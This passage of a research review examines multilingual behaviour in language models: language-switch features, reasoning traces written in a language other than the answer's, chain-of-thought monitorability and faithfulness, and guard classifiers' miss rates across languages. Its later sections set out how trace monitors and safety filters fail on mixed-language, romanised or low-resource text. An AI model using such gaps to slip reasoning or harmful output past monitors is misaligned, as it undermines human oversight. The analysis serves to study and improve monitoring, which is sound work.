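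In all five models, the feature grew stronger over the tokens leading up to the switch. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team on sparse autoencoders for its models, presents the same analysis and suggests that an unusually high value may precede a switch. It also describes one case in which Qwen3 mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. When the researchers suppressed a highly active Chinese feature, the answer stayed in English.

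To test whether the feature contributes to the switch, Deng and colleagues subtracted it from the last layer's vector at the token just before the first Chinese one:

x′ = x − λ × d

Here d is the feature's direction and λ sets how much of it to remove. Switching to Chinese became less common, and a larger λ reduced it further. Subtracting an English feature made little difference, so the reduction doesn't come from disturbing the vector in general.

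This result need not contradict the failed feature experiments in Gemma, because the two interventions happen at very different points. The last layer's vector goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. If we ignore the rescaling before the output step, subtracting λ × d lowers the score of token i by λ × (d · e(i)), where e(i) is the token's own vector. If d · e(i) is 0.5 for a Chinese token and 0 for a Thai one, setting λ to 10 lowers the Chinese token's score by 5. At temperature 1, that divides its probability relative to the Thai token by about 148. The experiment shows that the feature helps produce the Chinese word, but it is weaker evidence about why the model was about to write one.

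The subtraction also had to be large to work well. Deng and colleagues think this is because earlier layers contain the feature too, and they warn that large changes can harm the model's other abilities. They then used the feature as a training signal instead.

### Could these signals give early warning?

A signal can predict a language switch without causing it. The features that separate Nynorsk from Swedish might work well in an alarm even though changing them has no effect. They could help where a check for foreign characters is weak because the two languages share an alphabet. The English signal at layer 16 of Gemma can change the output language, but if it is a default, it also appears when the model is about to write another language correctly, so an alarm based on it would go off during ordinary replies.

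The rising Chinese feature is the most promising candidate, but the published averages come only from replies that did switch. They can't show how often the feature rises and then falls without any Chinese appearing, which determines the number of false alarms. Averages can also make the rise look more gradual than it is. If the feature jumps one token before the switch in some replies and four tokens before it in others, the average will climb smoothly, even though there would be little warning in most replies.

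Switches are also rare. In the models that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way, usually fewer than 1% of replies contained an unwanted switch to Chinese, Russian or Korean. Suppose the rate is 0.8%, and an alarm catches 90% of the switches but goes off falsely on 1 in 10,000 tokens. In 100,000 replies of 500 tokens each, it would catch 720 of the 800 replies that switch. It would also go off in about 4,800 of the replies that don't, so only about one in eight flagged replies would contain a switch. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the system responds by choosing the next token more carefully, but not if it discards the whole reply.

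A developer may not need advance warning to prevent a single stray word. *Language Confusion Gate* showed that a token in the right language is nearly always among the top candidates, so a system that detects the problem at the last moment can usually still pick a suitable word. It can do this by checking the candidate tokens, without a sparse autoencoder. A feature would be more useful if it signaled the problem several tokens ahead, before the model reached a point where it could only finish the sentence naturally in the wrong language. Neither *SASFT* nor *Qwen-Scope* tests whether a feature can do this.

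Any such alarm also has to allow for language switches the user wants, such as when a Thai speaker asks how to write a name in Chinese. Measuring these features requires access to the model's internal vectors, so a business using a closed model through an online interface would depend on the developer to run the alarm.

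## What happens when a model reasons in one language and answers in another?

A reasoning model writes text called a reasoning trace before it answers. The trace is in ordinary words, so a person or a classifier can check it for mistakes or signs of a harmful plan. The check works only if the person or classifier can handle the trace's language, which may differ from the answer's. For example, a model can receive a question in Arabic, reason in English and reply in Arabic.

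### Why the language of the trace is left open

The best-documented case is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. During training, its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

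Neither reward depends on the language of the trace, but the training method can still change that language. The model writes 16 replies to each question, and the method compares each reply's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A(i) = (r(i) − average of r) / standard deviation of r

Training then makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a question is in Chinese, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Eight of the traces are entirely in Chinese, and four of them reach the right answer. The other eight mix in some English, and six of them reach it. Each correct reply then has an A of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. These values add up to about +2.1 for the mixed traces and −2.1 for the Chinese ones, so training makes mixing more common even though mixing itself earns no reward.

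There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reasoning model at several points in its training. Language mixing increased as training went on, and among replies to the same question, those that mixed languages did better than those that didn't.

The answer usually stays in the user's language. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found this across several models in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, and suggest that it happens because training signals focus on the final answer. That can only be part of the reason, because a program that checks whether a math answer is 60 gives the same result whatever the language of the sentence around it. Instruction and preference tuning, which use whole replies meant for people to read, probably contribute too.

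### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

For the released version of R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of example traces in a readable, conversational style. It then added a reward during reinforcement learning for keeping to the target language:

language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

DeepSeek added this to the other rewards. In the example above, a trace entirely in Chinese would earn an extra 1, and one with 10% English words would earn an extra 0.9. The average total would be 1.5 for the Chinese traces and 1.65 for the mixed ones, so mixing would still earn more. The Chinese traces would earn more only if English made up over a quarter of the words in the mixed ones. The reward therefore works best against mixing that does little to improve accuracy.

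DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that language consistency declined steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable on a math benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. A slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence that mixing languages helps models reason, though later papers often cite it for that claim. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the consistent traces easier to read.

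Li and colleagues counted language switches in several models' replies to 500 math problems in Chinese. The models included QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and related models.

| Model | Last main training stage | Replies with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.8% | 0.23% |
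| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

The counts exclude formulas. When the same problems were in English, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6% of its replies.

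R1 switched languages in more of its replies than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always selected the most probable token. Another possible explanation is that R1-Zero switched less often but stayed in the other language for longer, so a larger share of its text was not in Chinese (last column). DeepSeek's reward counts words rather than switches, and by that measure R1 was more consistent.

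The reward also can't teach a model to do something it never does. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes training Qwen-3-8B with a reward for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, and only because the prompt had asked for Japanese text. If all the traces in a group are in English, they earn the same language reward, so there is no Japanese trace to reinforce. A version of the model with extra Japanese pretraining reasoned in Japanese every time within a few hundred steps.

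That model performed about as well as English-reasoning models on most English tests but worse on several Japanese ones, perhaps because most of its training problems were in English. As a side effect of training, 84.8% of its traces began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. A monitor might mistake this for a sign that the model had flagged the request as improper.

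### Hard problems can change both languages at once

In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (August 2026), Shafique and Marchisio scored the language of the reasoning trace and the language of the answer separately. They tested five reasoning models and three ordinary chat models on PolyMath, a set of math problems, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu, and ran each test three times. The problems have four levels of difficulty: low (school), medium (high school and university), high (competitions) and top (the hardest olympiad problems and frontier mathematics).

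Each prompt contained a problem in one of these languages and an instruction to think and answer in that language. The two scores are:

- Thinking consistency = traces in the requested language / all traces
- Answer consistency = answers in the requested language / all answers

Each trace or answer counts as either in the requested language or not, so the scores don't show how much of a trace was in another language.

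DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from DeepSeek's ablation, almost stopped using Bengali and Swahili when the problems went from low to medium difficulty.

| Language and level | Accuracy | Thinking consistency | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, low | 47.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Bengali, medium | 50.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Swahili, low | 4.5% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Swahili, medium | 35.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

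Accuracy rose even though the problems were harder. In Telugu, it also rose, from 22.9% to 41.9%, as both consistency scores fell sharply. Shafique and Marchisio think the model solved more problems because it had shifted to a language it handled better. The two levels contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but harder problems alone seem unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in Swahili accuracy. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model was doing better, even though a user who reads only Swahili could no longer understand its reasoning or its answer.

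The researchers call a drop of at least 30 percentage points between neighboring levels a breakdown. In Russian, the same model's thinking consistency fell more gradually, from 97.1% at the low level to 86.7% at the top level. Chinese is one of the languages best represented in training data, but OLMo-3-7B-Think's answer consistency in Chinese still fell from 77.6% at the low level to 13.9% at medium. Its traces were seldom in Chinese at any level.

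Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, by contrast, never reasoned in Arabic at any difficulty, despite the instruction to do so, and it behaved similarly in Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Yet for each of the eight languages, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language even on the hardest problems, so its users could read the answer but often not the reasoning behind it. It had the highest average accuracy of the eight models, at 62.3%, but it is also larger than the other reasoning models, so its accuracy can't be credited to the language it reasoned in.

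Shafique and Marchisio tested whether the instruction to think in Bengali or Telugu had itself caused the trouble by letting two of the models reason in any language and asking only for the answer in the user's language. On the hardest problems, answer consistency still fell below 90% in six of the eight languages for DeepSeek's model and in seven for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Letting the models choose their reasoning language therefore didn't reliably keep their answers in the user's language.

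Answer consistency did not break down in any of the ordinary chat models, so the trigger is more likely to be long reasoning than math. An English reasoning trace comes before the answer and may make the model more likely to answer in English, much as English passages did in the retrieval experiments. Qwen3-30B shows that training can prevent this.

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, and this can also change the language of its traces. Of the three methods in the study, AutoRound preserved accuracy best in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, but it gave the worst average thinking consistency in both. In DeepSeek's model, accuracy fell by 0.8 points and thinking consistency by 6.75. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably choose AutoRound and miss the larger drop in thinking consistency.

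All eight are open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the study covers only math. It doesn't show how the largest assistants of late 2026 behave, or what happens when a user asks for medical or legal advice.

### Does mixing languages improve reasoning?

Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on math problems in Chinese, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Without the block, the model used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", for stock phrases such as "wait a minute", and for words that were shorter or clearer than their Chinese equivalents. It sometimes switched to English entirely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

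On fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, however, the model did better when it could use only Chinese. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages would help, and guiding the model with it raised accuracy by 2.92 points. So some switches help, but the model didn't reliably make the right ones by itself.

Blocking English takes away both the model's freedom to switch languages and its use of English. Wang and colleagues came closer to separating these effects by restricting the script of the reasoning trace but not of the answer. On logic puzzles in Hindi, restricting the trace to Latin letters raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning, depending on the model. For Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, results were worst when the trace was restricted to the question's own script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese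 characters was no better than allowing only one of them. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from reasoning in a language the model knows well, often English, rather than from switching between languages.

Wang and colleagues also found that mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and that it increased as tasks got harder. The mix of scripts in the traces closely matched what the logit lens showed inside the models, which fits the earlier evidence of English-centered middle layers. Mixing was also more common in science and math than in other subjects, though part of that difference could come from the fastText detector, which is unreliable on lines that are mostly symbols.

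Switching languages can also be a sign that a model is reasoning poorly. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote a few coherent sentences in the requested language and then changed to English. Its accuracy was only 15.6% in French, 13.6% in Afrikaans and 5% in Swahili, far below its accuracy when it reasoned in English from the start. Changing to English partway through evidently didn't correct reasoning that had started badly.

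The broadest comparison is Lin and Jurgens's *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026). They collected 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages to make the CORE dataset. They then expanded it into ENCORE, which includes training data for six kinds of fine-tuning, and applied these to three models in seven languages. Across more than 80,000 traces, answers were more often correct when English dominated the reasoning, when the switched words had the right meaning, and when the languages were more evenly mixed, but less often correct when switching was dense.

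A reasoning trace can be evenly split between two languages and still rarely switch between them. Lin and Jurgens measure switching density as the share of adjacent token pairs in which the two tokens are in different languages. A 1,000-token trace that is half English and half Swahili has a density of about 0.001 if it switches once and about 0.1 if it switches 100 times.

These are correlations, and the one for density is not robust, since density had no significant effect on accuracy in CORE alone. Also in CORE, models reasoned mainly in English for most prompts, but often mainly in Chinese for prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. An English-speaking reviewer therefore can't assume that a model will fall back on English.

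Deliberate language mixing has worked better than spontaneous mixing. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained models on traces that were mostly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. On competition math translated into Korean, Gemma 3 4B scored 55.8% with mixed traces, 48.1% with English ones and 25.6% with Korean ones. Mixed traces also scored highest in four of the other five comparisons, which included tests of Korean language and culture. The exception was math on the larger Kanana 1.5 8B, where English-only traces scored higher.

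### Who can read the trace?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a score for how well a person can follow a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade each trace from 0 to 4 on two scales:

- Legibility: whether the user can follow the reasoning without help.
- Coverage: whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer.

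The rubric gives a reasoning trace 0 for legibility, the same grade as gibberish, if it is entirely in a language other than the prompt's. A trace that mixes languages gets 2, and only a trace that is wholly in the prompt's language and easy to follow gets 4. In one example, a model is asked in English about the longest side of a right triangle and works out the answer correctly in German. Its trace gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

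This rule is based on the assumption that the first person to monitor a trace is the one who wrote the prompt. Emmons and colleagues chose it because an unexpected change of language is an anomaly that a monitor should flag. They acknowledge that it may not suit translation tasks, which can require reasoning in another language, or models whose dominant reasoning language differs from the user's. They suggest that a future version could accept any widely used human language.

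Under the rule, traces from a model like Qwen3-30B for Arabic questions would get 0 for legibility, even if they were in flawless English that a reviewer at the company could read. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a trace is unreadable to everyone or only to the user.

The published legibility scores don't reveal this problem. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum. But the questions came from sets such as Humanity's Last Exam and AIME, which are mostly in English, so the scores give little idea of what an Arabic speaker would see. R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese. The scores also cover only correct answers, so they leave out the traces where a model became confused, drifted into another language and got the answer wrong.

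### Does the answer depend on the trace equally in every language?

A readable trace can still mislead if the model reached its answer in a way the trace doesn't describe. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they often alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school math problems in 11 languages. The researchers made the models reason in the language of the question, changed a number in the last sentence of the trace, and counted how often the model gave the false number as its answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the false number in 12% of cases in English, but in 40% to 61% in the other languages. This suggests that its English answers depended less on the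 final step of the trace.

The pattern varied between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B repeated the false number least often in Chinese (7%), compared with 24% in English and 56% in Thai. Two Qwen3 models rarely repeated it in any language, possibly because they had seen the test problems in training. A trace can also be faithful even when the model doesn't repeat the false number, because the model may have detected that the last line contradicts the correct calculation above it.

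Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that such differences arise because a model relies more on its trace when it can't simply recall the answer. They gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages and replaced one word of each trace with its opposite. On questions that mainly test knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, this shifted the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. On math and logic questions, reliance on the trace did not consistently rise in languages with less text. This fits the hypothesis, because a model has to work those answers out in any language.

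Only 35% of the models' Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba figures should be read with some caution. But the difference remained when Resck and colleagues compared only questions with valid answers in both languages. On the knowledge questions, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On the math and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

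Resck and colleagues conclude that reading a model's reasoning traces may be most informative in languages with little text, where developers test it least often. That may be too hopeful, since a trace can determine the answer without revealing everything that influenced it. They cite another 2026 study, by Onyame and colleagues, in which nearly all traces across languages failed to mention misleading hints. A monitor looking for the influence of such a hint would find nothing to flag, even if the answer followed closely from the rest of the trace.

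### English for the monitor or the user's language for the user?

If a model reasons in English and answers in Arabic, a parent who reads only Arabic and asks about fever medicine can read the dose but can't check how the model calculated it. A monitor that works best in English can follow the whole calculation. If the model reasoned in Arabic instead, the parent could check the calculation, but the monitor would be less able to follow it.

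Zhao and colleagues found that models often ignored instructions to reason in the user's language. Starting the reasoning trace for the model with a sentence in that language worked much better but lowered accuracy. For Yoruba, this raised the share of Qwen3-14B's reasoning in the right language from 7% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 42% to 20%. For French, the share rose from 1% to 94%, and accuracy fell from 72% to 64%.

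The reasoning itself also differs between languages, so a trace in the user's language is not simply a translation of what the model would have written in English. Zhao and colleagues swapped traces between versions of the same math problems in different languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached 87% accuracy on the Telugu problems when given its Chinese traces, but only 40% on the Chinese problems when given its Telugu traces. The Telugu traces evidently contained worse reasoning. Making a model reason in Telugu would therefore show the user a different and often weaker solution, rather than the reasoning behind the better one.

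The developer could let the model reason in English and translate the trace for the user. This would keep the stronger reasoning, but it wouldn't fix any mistake the model made in understanding the question. Son and colleagues found that models reasoning in English about Korean prompts often mistranslated them, especially where the meaning depended on Korean culture, and sometimes drifted off topic as the errors accumulated. An English-speaking reviewer could read a coherent solution to the wrong problem. Someone would have to compare the trace with the original question to notice the mistake. Keeping the user's key terms in the trace, as Son and colleagues did, would make that comparison easier.

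No study published in 2026 appears to have tested directly how well a trace monitor detects the same misbehavior in different languages. The faithfulness experiments show whether altering a trace changes the answer, and the legibility score shows whether the user could read the trace, but neither gives a monitor's miss rate or false-alarm rate. A test of monitors across languages would need both easy and hard tasks. In the PolyMath study, DeepSeek's small model reasoned in Bengali on easy problems but almost never on harder ones, so a test with only hard problems would include almost no Bengali traces.

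## How well do output classifiers work when the language changes?

Researchers have published error rates in many languages for guard models, the classifiers that label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts a classifier passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Both can change with the language. A low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a classifier works in a language, because a classifier that can't interpret the language may flag no text at all.

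### What a guard model reads and returns

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for 17 languages that takes a prompt and, optionally, the reply. It gives yes-or-no labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. It also lists the categories of any violation, such as hate or violent crime. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a classifier that also takes a list of rules and identifies the one a text breaks, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, takes only prompts, so the language of the reply doesn't affect its results.

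To judge a reply, a classifier has to understand both the prompt and the reply, even if the prompt is in Arabic and the reply is in English. *SingGuard* points out that an assistant can safely refuse a harmful request, and that a neutral-looking reply can be harmful because of the question it answers. For example, "Yes, that amount is enough" could be about flour or poison. None of the evaluations below reports separate results for mixed-language pairs. Most test only prompts, so they are indirect evidence about replies.

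Many of these studies report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall, R, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether false alarms or misses are more common. A perfect classifier scores 1 on all three measures, or 100 if they are percentages.

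### One classifier for every language

PolyGuard is a single classifier that reads each text in its original language. Kumar and colleagues built it by fine-tuning general language models on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. On their own test set of 29,000 examples, the main version had an F1 of 87.1 for prompts and 74.1 for replies. Llama Guard 3, an older classifier from Meta, scored 68.0 and 65.7.

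PolyGuard also did better in English than in other languages on four outside benchmarks. The smallest drop was from 74.4 to 69.5, and the largest, on XSafety, was from 72.1 to 35.3. Some of the XSafety drop may come from incorrect labels, since they were generated automatically and every other classifier in the comparison also did much worse outside English.

PolyGuard also scored lower on mixed-language text than on English. On one set of prompts, its F1 was 94.1 in English and 88.6 when the prompts mixed languages. On another, it was 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 in mixed text. The mixed text perhaps scored higher than the translations because it kept some English.

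A developer can't collect examples in every language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages with training examples in only 13. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similar their vectors were in an existing multilingual model, then trained a small classifier on one or two languages from each group. This method depends on the shared representations that interpretability studies have found, so it should work less well for a language that resembles none of the training languages.

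A multilingual classifier can also learn to treat a language as a warning sign. If most of the Thai examples in its training data are harmful, it may flag harmless Thai text. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by including both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that the classifier would have to learn to recognize intent instead of keywords.

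The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a miss rate of 9.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. These are averages over seven benchmarks, at least some of which are entirely in English, so they don't show how well the model works in any particular language. As with the alarms for language switches, most of its flags would be false if harmful prompts were rare. At these rates, if 1,000 of a million prompts were harmful, the classifier would catch 905 and flag about 43,000 harmless ones.

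### Translating into English first

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) uses one module to detect the language, a second to translate the text into English, and a third to judge whether the English version is safe. Text already in English goes straight to the third module, a safety model with 3 billion parameters that writes a short assessment before giving its label.

Researchers tested X-Guard on 500 replies from a model without safety training, translated into 132 languages. It was 97.2% accurate in English and 70.4% across all the languages. The researchers traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. The translation model originally covered about 50 languages, and its output was much worse in the ones they added. They also suspected that the translation model had seen little harmful text in training, so they fine-tuned it on translations of such text.

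The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reads each language directly. X-Guard was more accurate than this model in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% against 75.0%), but less accurate in French (70.4% against 87.2%), Spanish and Italian. X-Guard's poor result in French is surprising because French is usually easy to translate into English. The two systems have different safety models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

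### Reading the model's own features

A developer with access to a model's internal vectors can also look for harmful text in its sparse features. *Qwen-Scope* tests this in 13 languages with two Qwen3 models. For each language, the researchers used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to find useful features. They scored each feature f by

Δ(f) = share of toxic texts that activate f − share of clean texts that activate f

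and kept up to ten features with the highest scores at each layer. They then flagged a new text if any of these features became active on any token. This requires no further training, and a reviewer can see which word set off the alarm.

In English, the best layer of each model had an F1 above 0.90 on 1,000 new texts, half of them toxic. A rule that flagged every text would have scored 0.67. The English features also worked well when applied to Russian, French and several other European languages, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters.

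Features chosen separately for each language overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages. This fits the earlier evidence that languages share representations unevenly. The weak transfer to Chinese also resembles Yoo and colleagues' finding that Qwen's assistant direction differed considerably between Chinese and English.

Developers may not need many examples to find features for a new language. The method kept about 99% of its performance on average with 10% of the original examples. Someone would still have to collect and label a few hundred texts in Amharic.

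### Replies that change language partway through

PolyGuard's mixed-language tests used prompts, and none of these studies tested long replies that start in one language and end in another. Still, each classifier's design suggests where it would fail on such replies.

A single classifier gives one label to the whole reply. Suppose a reply opens with harmless text in English and ends with harmful text in Yoruba. A classifier that works well in English but poorly in Yoruba gets clear evidence of safety from the opening and only weak evidence of danger from the ending, so it may pass a reply that it would have flagged if all the text had been in English.

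X-Guard's language detector could label a mixed-language reply as English because it opens with a long English passage, and the rest would then reach the safety model untranslated. X-Guard has a separate route for text in several languages, but the detector first has to recognize the mixture, and language identification is unreliable on short passages.

The feature method checks every token, so toxic English at the end of an Amharic reply should still trigger it. If the toxic part is in Amharic, the English features may not activate. Checking every token also makes false alarms more likely in long replies, because a small chance of error at each token adds up.

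Classifying each passage separately would help a single classifier detect a harmful ending, but the classifier could miss context from the other passages. If a reply names a medicine in English and gives an unsafe dose in Thai, each passage looks harmless on its own. Switching languages can therefore weaken safety filters, even in ordinary conversations.

### Prompts and replies in separate tests

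PolyGuard's score was 13 points lower for replies than for prompts. The separate tests in *SingGuard* show that not every classifier has this weakness. The table gives average F1 scores over nine sets of prompts and eight sets of replies. The researchers used GPT-5.1, a general model, as a classifier.

| Model | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 84.9 | 86.0 |
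| Llama Guard 3 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| WildGuard | 82.7 | 72.5 |
| Granite Guardian | 76.7 | 60.9 |

The two columns come from different test sets, so a gap of a few points means little. But three of the models did about equally well on both, while Granite Guardian's score fell by almost 16 points. A developer who chose WildGuard over Llama Guard 3 for its prompt score would get the model that is worse at judging replies.

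*SingGuard* also tests prompts in many languages and reports precision and recall separately. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, 97% of the prompts GPT-5.1 flagged were harmful, but it missed 55% of the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro missed 31%. Several models show this pattern of high precision and low recall, which the paper attributes to under-flagging in languages other than English. Newer models from both developers may do better.

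### African languages and Bangla

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts in ten African languages with their English versions. A language model wrote English scenarios set in particular countries, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. In a Swahili example about aid for refugees in Goma, the user asks how to register a charity there in the safe prompt and asks for help with a fraudulent appeal in the unsafe one. Native speakers labeled the prompts and corrected machine translations into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The test set has about 1,000 prompts in each language.

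In the African languages, nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less. Weighted F1 averages the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, and random guessing would score about 50% because about half the prompts were unsafe. The models that were better at recognizing unsafe prompts often had larger performance gaps between English and the African languages.

Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless prompts. Closed general models made far fewer errors of both kinds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, also did well overall but scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6%, so the languages themselves are not the obstacle. Specialized guard models may be worse than general ones in languages where they had little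 training data.

Guard models did no better on Bangla in *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026). Three of them missed between 30% and 57% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script. Llama Guard 3 missed the most, while PolyGuard missed 33% even though Bangla isn't one of its 17 languages. Many people write Bangla in Latin letters, and two of the three models missed considerably more of the same prompts when they were written that way. A test in the standard script therefore doesn't show how well a classifier works on everyday writing.

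Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier on Bangla in several written forms, and it missed no more than 1% of unsafe prompts in any of them. That result probably overstates how well the classifier works, because its test data came from the same six sources as its training data. Most of the safe prompts were also customer-service requests that the researchers had made by applying templates to product reviews, and the classifier may have learned to recognize those templates. Still, the result suggests that a small model with suitable training data can do much better than a large general-purpose guard model.

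### Five open systems in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published the most detailed comparison with native speakers in October 2026. They tested five open systems:

- A list of offensive words that flags any text containing one of them.
- A multilingual toxicity classifier.
- Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters.
- Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters.
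- PolyGuard with 7 billion parameters.

Sabadin and colleagues chose two kinds of test text from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, collections that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The harmful texts, about 140 in each language, express hatred without slurs or explicit insults. The harmless ones only resemble hate speech, as when a post quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. A classifier that relies on vocabulary should do badly, because the harmless texts often contain more offensive words than the harmful ones.

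The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a system gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The word list produces no scores, so the study used its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and harmless texts it labels correctly. The study also used balanced accuracy for the native speakers who had labeled the texts. For a yes-or-no label, balanced accuracy equals AUC.

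| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
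| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French. Native speakers labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless French texts as hateful, which makes the French standard easy to meet. The fourth exception is PolyGuard in Dutch, whose shortfall was only just within the margin of error.

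The two larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, raising the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81. No language got noticeably worse, but scores in Arabic and Hindi, which the models handled worst, improved little or not at all. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the larger one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

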